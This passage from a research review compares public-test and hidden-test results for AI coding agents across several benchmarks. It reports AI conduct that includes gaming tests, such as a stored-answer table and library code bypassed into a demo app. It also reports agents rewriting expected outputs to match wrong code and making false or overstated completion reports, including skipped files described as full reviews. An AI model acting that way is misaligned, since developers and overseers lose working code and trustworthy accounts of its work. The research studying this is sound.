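The more programs a framework gets past the public tests, the more room there is for false acceptances. In the retry calculations, the number of correct programs and the gap both grew with each attempt. Two rates therefore give a fairer comparison than the gap alone. Let g be the gap and h the share of problems solved on the hidden tests, and assume that every program that passes the hidden tests also passes the public ones. Then

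false-acceptance rate = g ÷ (1 − h)

share of public-test passes that are wrong = g ÷ (g + h)

The pass rates show how much larger CodeSIM's gap would have to be than DryRUN's for each rate to be higher under CodeSIM.

| On the hard problems | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3-flash |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that are wrong, CodeSIM | 58.6% | 42.3% |
| Programs that are wrong, DryRUN | 46.8% | 50.4% |
| CodeSIM has the higher false-acceptance rate if its gap is | more than 1.25 times DryRUN's | larger by any amount |
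| CodeSIM's public-test passes are more often wrong if its gap is | larger by any amount | more than 1.16 times DryRUN's |

With gemini-3-flash, CodeSIM produced fewer wrong programs than DryRUN but had a larger gap, so its wrong programs were more likely to pass the public tests. With gpt-5-mini, CodeSIM produced more wrong programs than DryRUN, and this alone could account for a gap up to 1.25 times as large as DryRUN's.

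One would also expect a higher false-acceptance rate from CodeSIM's stopping rule, since CodeSIM keeps working on any program that fails the public tests. DryRUN has no such rule and returns every program it finishes, including those that would fail a public test. With gemini-3-flash, DryRUN returned a wrong program without warning on 50.4% of the hard problems. CodeSIM would have done so on 42.3% even if all its wrong programs had passed the public tests.

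### What the DryRUN experiment can establish

The comparison on hard problems covers only 37 problems, each attempted three times, which gives 111 programs per method and model. With gpt-5-mini, DryRUN leads by 13 programs, or 12 points. If the 37 problems are a random sample of hard problems, each pass rate has a standard error of about 5 to 8 points, depending on how similar the three runs are. Chance could therefore explain both DryRUN's lead and CodeSIM's 8-point lead with gemini-3-flash.

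Silva and Perera also tested DryRUN's steps separately, using gpt-5-mini on the hard problems. Asking for a plan before the code raised the pass rate from 27.9% to 43.2%, and two revisions of the plan raised it to 48.6%. Two rounds of tracing invented inputs added only one more correct program out of 111, and the final polish added four. Most of DryRUN's advantage over direct generation therefore came from planning, and there is little evidence that the invented inputs prevented overconfidence.

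Errors can also go unnoticed when a model traces code without running it. On one contest problem with large numbers, CodeSIM's debugger outlined the calculation but never completed it. The test log already showed that the program failed, so the debugger labelled the code wrong without finding the fault. For the same problem, DryRUN chose an array of four small numbers and traced the code through to its outputs. This trace was easier to follow, but DryRUN had no correct answers to check the outputs against. Silva and Perera suggest running the code in future work to check the traces.

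Both models also ran with "minimal" reasoning effort. At a normal setting, a model would do much of the planning itself, so either framework might add less. Public tests seem to help weaker models more. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 13 of the 18 easy problems with CodeSIM but only 6 with DryRUN, where it often made syntax errors that running the code would have exposed.

More surprisingly, removing the examples from the task descriptions did not reduce either model's overall pass rate in direct generation. The pass rate of gpt-5-mini rose from 40.8% to 46.3%, although it fell from 83.3% to 75.9% on easy problems. However, Silva and Perera had a model replace the examples with a description of the input and output formats. In one problem, the new text specified that the input would be two integers separated by a space. Those descriptions may have helped, so the experiment doesn't show that examples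 are useless.

Contest problems are also unusually precise. Wang and colleagues got the opposite result on two less tightly defined tasks from AgentSWE, their benchmark in which coding agents build or modify other agents. They gave the coding agent zero, two or four visible cases and ran each condition three times. Two visible cases raised hidden-test scores a lot on both tasks, but four did not reliably help more than two. With no visible cases, all three agents built to translate scientific PDFs scored zero on the hidden cases. They averaged 34.3 out of 100 with two visible cases and 33.2 with four. Agents built to turn documents into slides averaged 4.2 with no visible cases, 33.5 with two and 15.2 with four.

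### Larger programs

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the gap on 30 programming tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run visible tests that check features one at a time, while the hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, a visible test might check that the program can join two tables, and a hidden test might join them, group the result and filter it in one query. A reference program passes both sets on every task.

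SpecBench measures the gap as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. An agent that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 35 points, even though a rule that required passing every visible test would reject its program. SpecBench's figures are therefore not directly comparable with Silva and Perera's, which count whole programs.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests on most tasks, but their hidden scores varied widely. Zhao and colleagues focus on the 90th percentile of the gap between visible and hidden scores, which only one run in ten exceeds. This percentile grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000. Size predicted the gap only weakly (R² = 0.21), so most of the variation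 had other causes.

The increase may come partly from larger programs having fewer visible tests per line of code. The smallest tasks average 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, or one test per 96 lines, while the largest average 45,600 lines and 54 visible tests, or one per 844 lines. Zhao and colleagues point out that larger programs also have more ways for features to interact. The finding may therefore not hold for a large project whose test suite has grown with its code.

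Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, meaning that the agent raises its score without achieving the intended goal. One of their experiments suggests that this interpretation is too broad. They added visible tests that combine features, some about as hard as the hidden tests. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could make the features work together once it had tests for them. On several other tasks the gap barely changed, which suggests that the agents couldn't solve the harder cases even with tests to guide them. On a C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points.

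More attempts did not remove the gap between visible and hidden test scores, and in several settings the largest gaps grew as the search continued. One search on the compiler task produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It also produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search selected programs by visible score, so it chose the table.

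### Agents that build other agents

The drop in AgentSWE was even larger. In tasks that involved creating a new agent, the coding agent could test its work on two visible cases before Wang and colleagues tested that work on six hidden ones. A model graded the results from 0 to 100. Eleven of these runs ended development with a score of at least 90 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones.

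Selecting the runs with the highest visible scores exaggerates the drop, because some of those scores are partly due to luck. But the drop also appeared without this selection when Wang and colleagues later had another model build agents for all ten creation tasks, with more time for each case. The agents averaged 70.3 on the visible cases and 31.5 on the hidden ones, and the hidden score was lower for every task.

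The hidden cases are designed to test requirements that the visible ones leave out, so they are probably harder. Also, in the original runs, 58% of the hidden trials that left an execution record failed before grading, nearly all because the new agent exited with an error or ran out of time.

In five other tasks, coding agents improve an existing agent. These tasks allow a cleaner comparison because the visible and hidden cases come from the same pool. The chosen version gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the hidden ones. In nine of the 25 runs, the score rose on the visible cases and fell on the hidden ones.

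Some of this difference comes from choosing the version with the best visible score. In 19 runs, the winner led the runner-up by at most one solved case, so the choice was often due to luck. But Wang and colleagues found code fitted to the visible cases in 14 of the 25 runs. On a set of office and research tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro added instructions for the kinds of task it had seen and used keywords to decide when to apply them. Its score rose by 59.4 points on the visible cases and fell by 15.1 on the hidden ones. Single results like this are imprecise, because the starting agent's score on the same benchmark had a standard deviation of 20.8 points across repeated measurements.

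Feedback did not always lead to a fix. In eight of ten runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro added features to existing agents, the feedback on the visible cases showed that the code violated a requirement, but the finished code still violated it on the hidden cases.

### Passing the tests without delivering the library

A program can also pass every behavioural test and still not be what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library for another web framework. The agents were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each run in GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI. A set of 222 browser tests checked whether the new table behaved like the original.

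These tests need a web page to run on, so they test a demonstration app. The app is supposed to use the library, but an agent can put the necessary code in the app instead. Ma and colleagues therefore checked whether the code for selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation was in the library or the app. They ran each condition three times per model. In two of the three conditions, agents could run the tests and see which passed, but could not read the test code.

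| Condition | Tests passed, Claude | Tests passed, GPT | Claude runs that bypassed the library | GPT runs that bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 165 to 189 | 148 to 173 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Access, with a warning that the tests are not the goal | 222 in all runs | 161, 221 and 222 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Access, with the warning removed | 222 in all runs | 221 or 222 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

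Agents without access to the tests wrote real but incomplete libraries. Nearly every run with access got an almost perfect score, but seven of the 12 bypassed the library for at least one function. The GPT run that passed only 161 tests built a working library but never ran the test suite, although it had access to it.

To confirm the result, Ma and colleagues disabled parts of the libraries and reran the tests. When they disabled the resizing code in one GPT library, all 29 resizing tests still passed, because the GPT agent had written that code twice and only the copy in the app had any effect. The same change to a Claude library made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

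Comparing visible and hidden test scores would miss this failure if the hidden tests also used the app. Detecting it requires a separate check of whether the library works. The study covers only one task, with three runs per condition, so it cannot show how common the problem is. The tests for that task also could not reach the requested library directly, which made the shortcut possible.

### Fitting weak tests and gaming them

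A large gap does not by itself show that an agent cheated. An agent can fit its code to weak tests while trying to meet the specification, by fixing the failures it sees and then stopping. The database programs in SpecBench often handled each feature separately but failed when a query combined them. An agent games the tests when it writes code to pass them without doing the task, as with the compiler that looked up stored answers. Zhao and colleagues found that such deliberate exploits were rare in the programs they inspected, and that failures to combine features or handle edge cases were much more common. The agents that bypassed the library are harder to classify. Ma and colleagues say they were not cheating, because the tests were accurate, the agents could not read them, and a proper library would also have passed. But one GPT agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness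 can observe", which suggests that it recognised the difference between the tests and the task. The distinction affects the remedy, because better tests can guide an agent that is trying to meet the specification, but an agent that games tests may game the new ones too.

### Final reports that the record contradicts

Some agents also reported success despite evidence of failure in their own records. In Ma and colleagues' study, one GPT agent said it had implemented the table with sorting, selection and resizing, but it had put everything in a single 1,758-line app file and delivered no library.

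Wang and colleagues compared the coding agents' final reports with the agents' actions, files and the feedback they had received. Six of the 42 reports on creating agents and three of the 19 on improving them contradicted these records. All nine were among the 40 reports in which the agents claimed that the work was complete. In the other 21, the agents admitted partial completion or failure, and none of those reports contradicted the records.

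In four of the six false reports on creating agents, the model said that its code worked or that it had verified the code, but it had never run the final version. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, said that its bug-repair program produced the required reports for both visible cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. In the other two reports, the model ignored earlier findings. Qwen3.6 called a web-research agent complete and said that all its citations worked, one round after the grader had given both visible cases 5 out of 100 and found no matching citations.

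The agents they modified made similar errors. In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered a modified agent, that agent reported results that its own logs or files contradicted. One said it had applied a change to a workspace exactly once, when the log showed it had never done so.

The count of nine false reports is narrow. Wang and colleagues did not treat a claim of completion as false merely because the finished agent failed its hidden cases, so an agent could pass both visible cases, honestly report success and still deliver something that did not work.

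## Agents that check their work with their own tests

A coding agent that adds a feature usually has no public tests for that feature. It runs the tests already in the repository, writes some of its own, and stops when they pass. Studies of unattended agents show that an agent whose own checks pass is at most slightly more likely to pass the hidden tests than one whose checks fail.

### How often generated tests are right

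Researchers first used generated tests to choose among programs. In CodeT (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a model writes many programs and many tests for a task, and the system groups the programs that pass the same tests. A group scores higher the more programs it contains and the more tests they pass. With one of OpenAI's Codex models, this raised the HumanEval pass rate from 47.0% to 65.8%. The system can still choose a wrong program if most of the programs and tests share the same mistake. In AgentCoder (2023), a separate agent writes the tests from the task description without seeing the code, which is meant to avoid shared mistakes.

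Both methods depend on tests with correct expected outputs, which models often get wrong. In *Nexus*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) manually examined the faulty tests that GPT-4.1-nano had written for seven benchmarks. On six benchmarks, 80% to 91% of the faulty tests had a wrong expected output, and the rest had an invalid input. On the seventh, none of the faulty tests had an invalid input.

The researchers then gave GPT-4.1-Mini each task's description and 20 fixed inputs, and asked for the correct output for each input. On LiveCodeBench, the model was right 45.5% of the time. CANDOR, an earlier method in which several agents discuss each answer, reached 46.3%. Nexus reached 57.7% according to the paper's abstract, but 56.7% according to its results table.

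Nexus also starts with a discussion, but its four agents have different jobs, such as looking for edge cases or working through a likely algorithm. The model then writes its own program for the task and runs it on each test input. If the program's output differs from the expected output, the model revises the expected output, up to five times. This step could make a test worse, because the program itself may be wrong, but on balance it helped. On LiveCodeBench, discussion alone made no difference, while running a program without the discussion added 8.5 points.

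| Benchmark | Right outputs, asking directly | Right outputs, Nexus | Tasks with all 20 right, asking directly | Tasks with all 20 right, Nexus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 79.9% | 93.7% | 27.4% | 65.9% |
| MBPP | 78.1% | 86.6% | 37.4% | 56.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 45.5% | 56.7% | 4.7% | 16.8% |

The last two columns matter most for a framework that accepts only programs that pass every test. Using only tests from GPT-4.1-Mini, such a framework would reject a correct program on 73% of HumanEval tasks and 95% of LiveCodeBench tasks. This may be why CodeSIM's score fell when it used tests that ChatGPT had written. If the wrong outputs were spread randomly across tasks, only about 1% of HumanEval tasks would have 20 correct outputs. The errors must therefore be concentrated in particular tasks, probably those the model misunderstands.

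Tests with correct expected outputs can still miss faulty programs. Huang and colleagues ran faulty programs on only the Nexus tests with correct expected outputs. These tests exposed 95% of the faulty HumanEval programs but only 43% of the faulty LiveCodeBench programs.

Models newer than GPT-4.1-Mini also struggle to write good test suites. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, four models wrote suites from a specification alone, and the researchers ran the suites on a correct program by a human developer and on wrong programs. Depending on the model, 30% to 56% of the suites passed the correct program. Claude Fable 5's suites passed it most often, but they failed only 13% of the wrong programs. GLM-5.2's suites failed 84% of the wrong programs but passed the correct one only 42% of the time. The figures for wrong programs are imprecise because they come from 7 to 20 repositories per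 model.

Models that write code well do not always test it well. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, asked 15 models to write code and, separately, tests for 17 finite element tasks. The finite element method simulates a physical object, such as a plate under load, by dividing it into small pieces. A test succeeded if it accepted a reference program and rejected the faulty programs paired with it. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct code in 87% of attempts, the highest rate of any model, but only 50% of its tests succeeded. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote correct code in 54% of attempts, and 74% of its tests succeeded.

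### Twenty requests in a row

BOBA-Bench, the benchmark in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tests agents that nobody corrects between requests. It has 280 chains of 20 requests, which rebuild part of the history of 140 Python projects. The agent receives each request in a fresh conversation and starts from the code as it stood after the previous request. After each request, a grader runs the hidden tests for that request and the earlier ones, but the agent never learns the result. Ten agents attempted every chain eight times.

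On average, the agents' final code passed every hidden test in 51% of attempts, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. When the same agents attempted requests one at a time, they completed about 95% of them.

| What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| Requests attempted one at a time | about 95% on average |
| Requests in a chain that caused no new test failure | 91% over all agents |
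| Requests in a chain, up to and including the first that broke a passing test | 77% to 89%, depending on the agent |
| All requests in a chain | 66% to 84%, depending on the agent |
| Chains whose final code passed every test | 51% on average |
| Chains in which no request ever failed a test | just under 40% on average |

The rate for all requests is low mainly because one mistake can count many times. A request counts as incomplete while a required test from an earlier request still fails, even if the new work is fine. About 27% of requests ended with a carried-over failure or a new one, and two thirds of those had only carried-over failures.

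Much of the drop from 95% to 51% is also arithmetic. An agent with an independent 95% chance of completing each request completes 20 in a row only 36% of the time. The researchers found that a constant failure rate per request predicts each agent's share of flawless chains to within three percentage points. The evidence that one mistake causes others therefore comes from controlled comparisons, not from the gap between single requests and whole chains.

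### Building on an unnoticed mistake

Later requests might fail because agents write code that is hard to extend, or because the earlier code contains a mistake. To separate these explanations, BOBA gave agents the same request on two versions of a project, one in which human developers had made all the earlier changes and one in which the agent had made them. Both versions passed the hidden tests up to that point. Across 11 models, the success rate was on average only one point lower on the agent's version, with individual models ranging from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher. Agents' code is therefore about as easy to extend as human code, provided it is correct.

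The researchers then let five models continue after a request that had failed its hidden tests without the agent detecting it. On average, the tests for the next request failed 18 percentage points more often than after a request that had passed. Difficult requests may come in groups, which could explain some of this difference, so for three of the models the researchers also ran the same next requests on the developers' correct code.

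| Failure rate of the next request | Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a request that passed | 3.8% | 4.3% | 9.6% |
| After an unnoticed failure | 21.8% | 28.5% | 25.0% |
| Same requests as the row above, on the developers' correct code | 13.1% | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Increase due to the faulty code, in points (95% interval) | 8.7 (−2.2 to 20.4) | 15.0 (5.7 to 24.8) | 19.4 (12.4 to 27.2) |

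For Kimi K3, the faulty code accounts for the whole increase. For Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, harder requests account for about nine points of the increase, and the rest of Fable 5's increase could be due to chance. It is also unclear how the faulty code contributes to the increase. Each model's increase was at least 14 points even when the next request did not touch the failed request's code, though these estimates are very imprecise. A mistake may affect such requests through other code that depends on the faulty code.

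*FeatureArc* reports a larger effect. It contains 73 software features, and the agent builds each one in 2 to 10 stages in one continuous session, again without feedback from hidden tests. Ten agents passed the first stage in 62.7% of runs, but their final code passed the tests for the whole feature in 28.5%. Agents passed the hidden tests for a stage's new behaviour 70.2% of the time when they had passed the previous stage and 22.6% when they had failed it.

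Most of this difference remains when agents are compared only on the same stage of the same feature, at 72.6% against 29.0%. Harder tasks therefore can't explain it, although the agents that failed the earlier stage may also have been weaker. BOBA's comparison avoids that problem by running the same model on both versions of the code. The effect may also be larger in FeatureArc because each stage extends the same feature, while only 29% of requests in BOBA-Bench use a function, class or module that the previous request introduced.

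In FeatureArc, agents missed their earlier failure in 94.9% of the stages that followed one, according to a majority vote of three language models that labelled the transcripts. One of the researchers labelled 60 stages that followed a failure, without seeing the models' answers, and agreed on 56. Agents noticed the mistake in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. Detection therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle than repair, though the mistakes agents notice may also be easier to fix. Only 14 of the 525 runs with at least one failed stage ended with a working feature.

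### The information in a passing self-check

In BOBA-Bench, agents ran a test tool before 97% of their 55,487 submissions. Of the submissions that followed a passing run, 8.3% still failed the hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. These figures imply a failure rate of about 9% for submissions without a passing run.

*FeatureArc* reports a similar result. Agents ended 73.8% of stages with a passing self-test, and 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing self-test. Among agents on the same stage of the same feature, the hidden-test pass rates were 52.9% and 47.9%.

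The studies count self-checks in different ways, so their percentages are not directly comparable. To put them on the same scale, the table gives the share of right submissions (R) and of wrong submissions (W) that have a passing self-check, for three sets of data. A pass multiplies the odds that a submission is right by R ÷ W, so it is uninformative when R and W are equal. The values for all BOBA submissions and for FeatureArc are calculated from the rates above.

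| Data | What counts as a passing self-check | What the hidden tests cover | R | W | R ÷ W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOBA, all submissions | A clean test run before submission | The new request and earlier behaviour | 61% | 59% | 1.04 |
| BOBA, sample of 600 | The last test command passed | The new request and earlier behaviour | 73% | 78% | 0.94 |
| FeatureArc | The final self-test passed | The stage's new behaviour only | 77% | 70% | 1.10 |

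Even the highest ratio is close to 1. In FeatureArc, a passing self-test would raise a 50% chance of success to about 52%. The sample of 600 contains equal numbers of failed and successful submissions from five models, in runs that used one conversation for the whole chain. Its ratio is below 1, but this could easily be chance.

These comparisons may understate the value of self-checks, because agents seem to test more when a request is difficult. In the sample of 600, they had written test files for 22% of the failed submissions and 10% of the successful ones. Errors in the hidden tests would also weaken the measured relationship between self-checks and success. A model that re-examined disputed BOBA failures by running the code attributed 795 of all 4,787 failures to the hidden tests. However, nearly all of the failed requests had another attempt that passed, so few were impossible.

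FeatureArc describes self-tests as least reliable right after a failed stage, when only 24.5% of stages with a passing self-test also passed the hidden tests, compared with 71.3% after a passed stage. Most of that difference reflects the lower success rate after a failure. Among all stages, with or without a passing self-test, 22.6% passed the hidden tests after a failed stage and 70.2% after a passed one. The pass rate for stages with a passing self-test was therefore only about two points higher than the overall rate after a failure, and about one point higher after a pass.

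Agents also tended to dismiss failing self-tests. In 321 of the 367 FeatureArc stages that ended with one, the agent said the failure was unrelated or had existed before. It had run the test on the stage's starting code to confirm this in only 23 of them. Some of these dismissals were probably right, since almost half of the stages that ended with a failing self-test passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour. But in at least 43 of the 300 failed submissions in the BOBA sample, the agent's own output had listed a failing test that also failed in grading.

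### Why own tests miss mistakes

Agents edit their code until it passes their own tests, which makes the final test result much less informative about whether the code is correct. Suppose an agent's tests initially fail 60% of its wrong programs. Some of the agent's edits fix the mistake, while others only satisfy the tests. Every program eventually passes, so a pass can't distinguish correct programs from wrong ones, even though testing has increased the number of correct programs.

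Results from Hamdi and colleagues fit this account. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote correct finite element code in 33% of attempts without running it, and in 66% when it could test and revise the code. But agents still submitted wrong programs after running their own checks. The researchers collected 249 such submissions from six models and identified six causes. A submission can have more than one cause.

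| Cause | Share of failed submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests omit relevant cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a solver only on a regular cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
| The tests check only general properties | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took the symmetry of a matrix as evidence that the whole calculation was right |
| The code and the expected result contain the same error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the wrong meaning in both |
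| The agent changes the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the code | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
| The agent edits the code after its last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna changed a formula that had passed, and the new version gave impossible negative values |
| The test allows too large an error | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna's tolerance was larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would pass |

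Three language models judged the cause of each failure, and they gave identical answers for only 104 of the 249 submissions. A fourth model decided the rest. Because the analysis includes only failures, it doesn't show how often a passing self-check is right, or whether successful agents tested better.

*FeatureArc* makes part of that comparison for test coverage. The agent's checks covered every acceptance criterion in the specification in 68.4% of stages. On the same stage of the same feature, agents that checked every criterion passed the hidden tests 50.4% of the time, compared with 38.5% for agents that checked only some. This 12-point difference is larger than the five-point difference between passing and failing self-tests, so what an agent tests may be more informative than whether the tests pass.

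Tests that cover every criterion don't help if the agent expects the wrong behaviour. In 239 stages, the agent started from code with no known failure, checked every criterion and ended with a passing self-test, but still failed the hidden tests. Wrong logic or a misread specification caused 54% of these failures. One of the researchers examined 60 of the 239 to see whether the hidden tests were unfair. In 34, the failed requirement was explicit in the specifications. In the other 26, it followed from the specifications or from the code the agent started with.

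An agent may also fail to test old behaviour because it doesn't know that anyone needs it. In one BOBA chain, GPT-5.6 added three Python decorators (markers that change how a function behaves) to a command-line library. Two of them could each register a command when used alone. The next request, made in a new conversation, was to make the three work together. GPT-5.6 saw in the project's history that the decorators were new and concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve. It redesigned them, and all 41 visible tests for that part of the library passed. Two hidden tests from the previous request failed because the decorators no longer worked alone.

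Such breakages are common in BOBA-Bench, where in 44% of the chains' first failures the agent broke something that had worked before, usually its own work from an earlier request. FeatureArc's agents did this much less. Among runs in which the new behaviour had worked at every stage, 7.3% had lost some of it by the end. The two percentages have different denominators, but memory may explain part of the difference, because only FeatureArc's agents kept the same session throughout.

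### Review by another agent

BOBA tested whether a second agent could catch mistakes that the first one overlooked. Ten models each reviewed 2,180 finished implementations, half of them correct. Every wrong implementation had a correct counterpart by the same author for the same request. The reviewers could write and run tests but did not know who had written the code. On average, they were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

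This average covers reviewers that erred in opposite directions. Seven reviewers, including all the Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT reviewers caught more mistakes but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct implementations. Even the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, judged both implementations correctly in only 19% of pairs. The reviewers' own test suites did worse, passing the correct implementation and failing the wrong one in only 2% to 13% of pairs.

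The wrong implementations had been submitted as finished, so many of the obvious mistakes were probably already gone. The even split between right and wrong implementations is also artificial, since about 8.6% of submissions fail in ordinary BOBA runs. At that failure rate, Opus 5.5 would reject about nine of every 100 submissions, and only two of those nine would be wrong.

The GPT reviewers also accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, but only 37% to 52% of those by other models. The reviewers did not know which model had written the code, so they may have missed their own mistakes because they made the same assumptions when reviewing as when writing. The difference was smaller for Opus 5.5, which accepted 91% of its own wrong implementations and 75% of those by other models.

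Hamdi and colleagues got more promising results by having separate agents write and test the code during development. One agent wrote the finite element code, and another wrote tests from the task description and decided when to submit. The tester could run the code but not read it. It kept its tests from one version to the next and sent the coder written feedback. With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, the estimated chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed was 88.8%. When each model worked alone and wrote its code in one response, the estimate was 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable.

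The separation may not explain all of the improvement, because the single-response models could not run or revise their code, and Hamdi and colleagues did not give Astra or Fable those abilities without a separate tester. With the roles reversed, the figure was 84.7%. Across both arrangements, the testers still approved 16 wrong programs out of 170.

### One outside message

In another BOBA experiment, whenever the agent's code failed a request's hidden tests, the agent received a short message with only the information that verification had failed. It then had one chance to repair its work. The average share of chains with fully working final code rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 points across the ten models, and the 95% interval included zero for three of them. But the share of chains in which the agent broke a passing test also rose, by 3 to 9 points.

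The extra information seems to matter more than the extra attempt. Starting a fresh conversation on the same faulty code, without the message, did not help the three models tested this way. With the message, five models repaired 29% to 45% of their failures in one round. After a successful repair, their next request failed 3% to 12% of the time, compared with 23% to 31% after an unsuccessful one. Part of this difference may be because agents repair the easier failures.

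Repeating the message had diminishing returns. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of failures after one message and 54% to 59% after eight. Naming the failing tests once worked about as well as sending the bare message three times, probably because the agent could then see which of its assumptions to question.

A real user or monitoring system would sometimes reject correct work, so the researchers also sent the failure message to GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra after randomly chosen correct submissions. In about 98% of these false alarms, the code still passed after the agent's changes. Rejecting one correct submission in ten reduced chain completion by at most two points, but rejecting half of them removed most of the benefit. These false alarms were random. A reviewer that misunderstands a request in the same way as the agent might reject correct work and accept wrong work on that request,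 which could do more harm.

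## What agents report when they say the work is done

Outside an experiment, nobody tells the agent or the developer that hidden tests have failed. The developer usually decides whether to accept the work after reading the agent's final report. Researchers can check whether the agent did what it said it did by comparing that report with the transcript, which records the commands the agent ran, the files it opened and the output it received. A report can accurately describe what the agent did even if the code is wrong.

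### False claims in real coding sessions

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between coding agents and developers who had agreed to share their logs from public repositories. They started with 1,221 passages that an earlier study had labelled as inaccurate self-reports. They kept a case only if the user had challenged the agent's claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error. Two researchers independently compared the claims with the records and classified 339 claims. They could not tell from the records what had happened in another 56.

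| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent raised a search limit and promised the user all the results, but the page still requested only 100 |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent said a tool prints no completion message in trial mode, and the user showed that it does |
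| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent called a new fix "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for an older version |

A few claims fall into more than one category. The most common overstatement of success was a claim that the work was complete when a required part was missing (110 claims).

Agents also made such claims after tests had passed. In one session, the agent had to make sure that new, rebuilt and recovered database tables all had the same indexes. It announced "All tasks complete" after two tests that compared the indexes passed. But if a table already had a key made up of several columns, the agent's code stopped before creating the indexes, so any missing ones would have stayed missing. Neither test covered this case. In another session, the agent reported "Done" after 225 tests passed, but it had pushed the changes to the wrong repository, which no test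 of the code could have caught.

The 69.3% is a share of claims that users challenged and agents then admitted were wrong, so it doesn't show how often reports are false. Users probably notice a broken feature more readily than a wrong explanation. To estimate how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues took a separate random sample of 435 reports, one per session. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%), and two or more in 100. "Unfaithful" includes claims that went beyond the evidence, whether or not they turned out to be false. Reports contained nearly six claims on average, counting only those the researchers could judge. The accuracy figures for their detector imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful.

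*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* applied a much stricter standard to the same collection, SWE-chat. Claude Opus 5 judged whether agents had oversold their success and found severe cases in 1.8% of sessions. A case counted as severe only if the agent's conduct was flagrant, such as inventing a test result, or if the consequences were serious, such as untested code reaching production. In one milder case, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login the agent couldn't get past. Many of the claims in the 37.2% are probably this mild.

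Correcting a false claim still takes time. After a challenge, users sent an average of 4.3 more messages or groups of messages (median three), and the agent spent an average of 12.7 minutes on recorded work (median 5.6).

A model can find many unfaithful claims from the transcript alone. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra, using their categories as a guide. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims in the random sample, and 91% of its flags were correct. When they simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. The researchers used their own labels as the correct answers, so the detector may share some of their errors.

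### Reviews that skip files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured one kind of false claim under controlled conditions. In their benchmark, OverclaimBench, an agent reviews a set of files and reports what it finds. The five tasks are a security audit, a check of cloud infrastructure settings, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a review of mathematical proofs and a sprint plan for a software team. The files for each task fit within every model's context window, so lack of space did not force any agent to skip files. The researchers planted one to four defects in each set.

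Twelve models each ran 20 times on every task, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared what the agent said about its coverage with the record of files read.

| What the agent read and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read at least part of every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
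| Skipped files but claimed a full review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |

Agents skipped files in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they misled the user by claiming a full review or by not mentioning the skipped files, even though the prompt had asked them to report the scope of their review.

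Among incomplete runs, Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of misleading reports (59%) and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest (96%). Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 85% on the two tasks it accepted. Grok-4.6 seldom claimed a full review outright, but in two thirds of its incomplete runs it did not mention that the review was incomplete.

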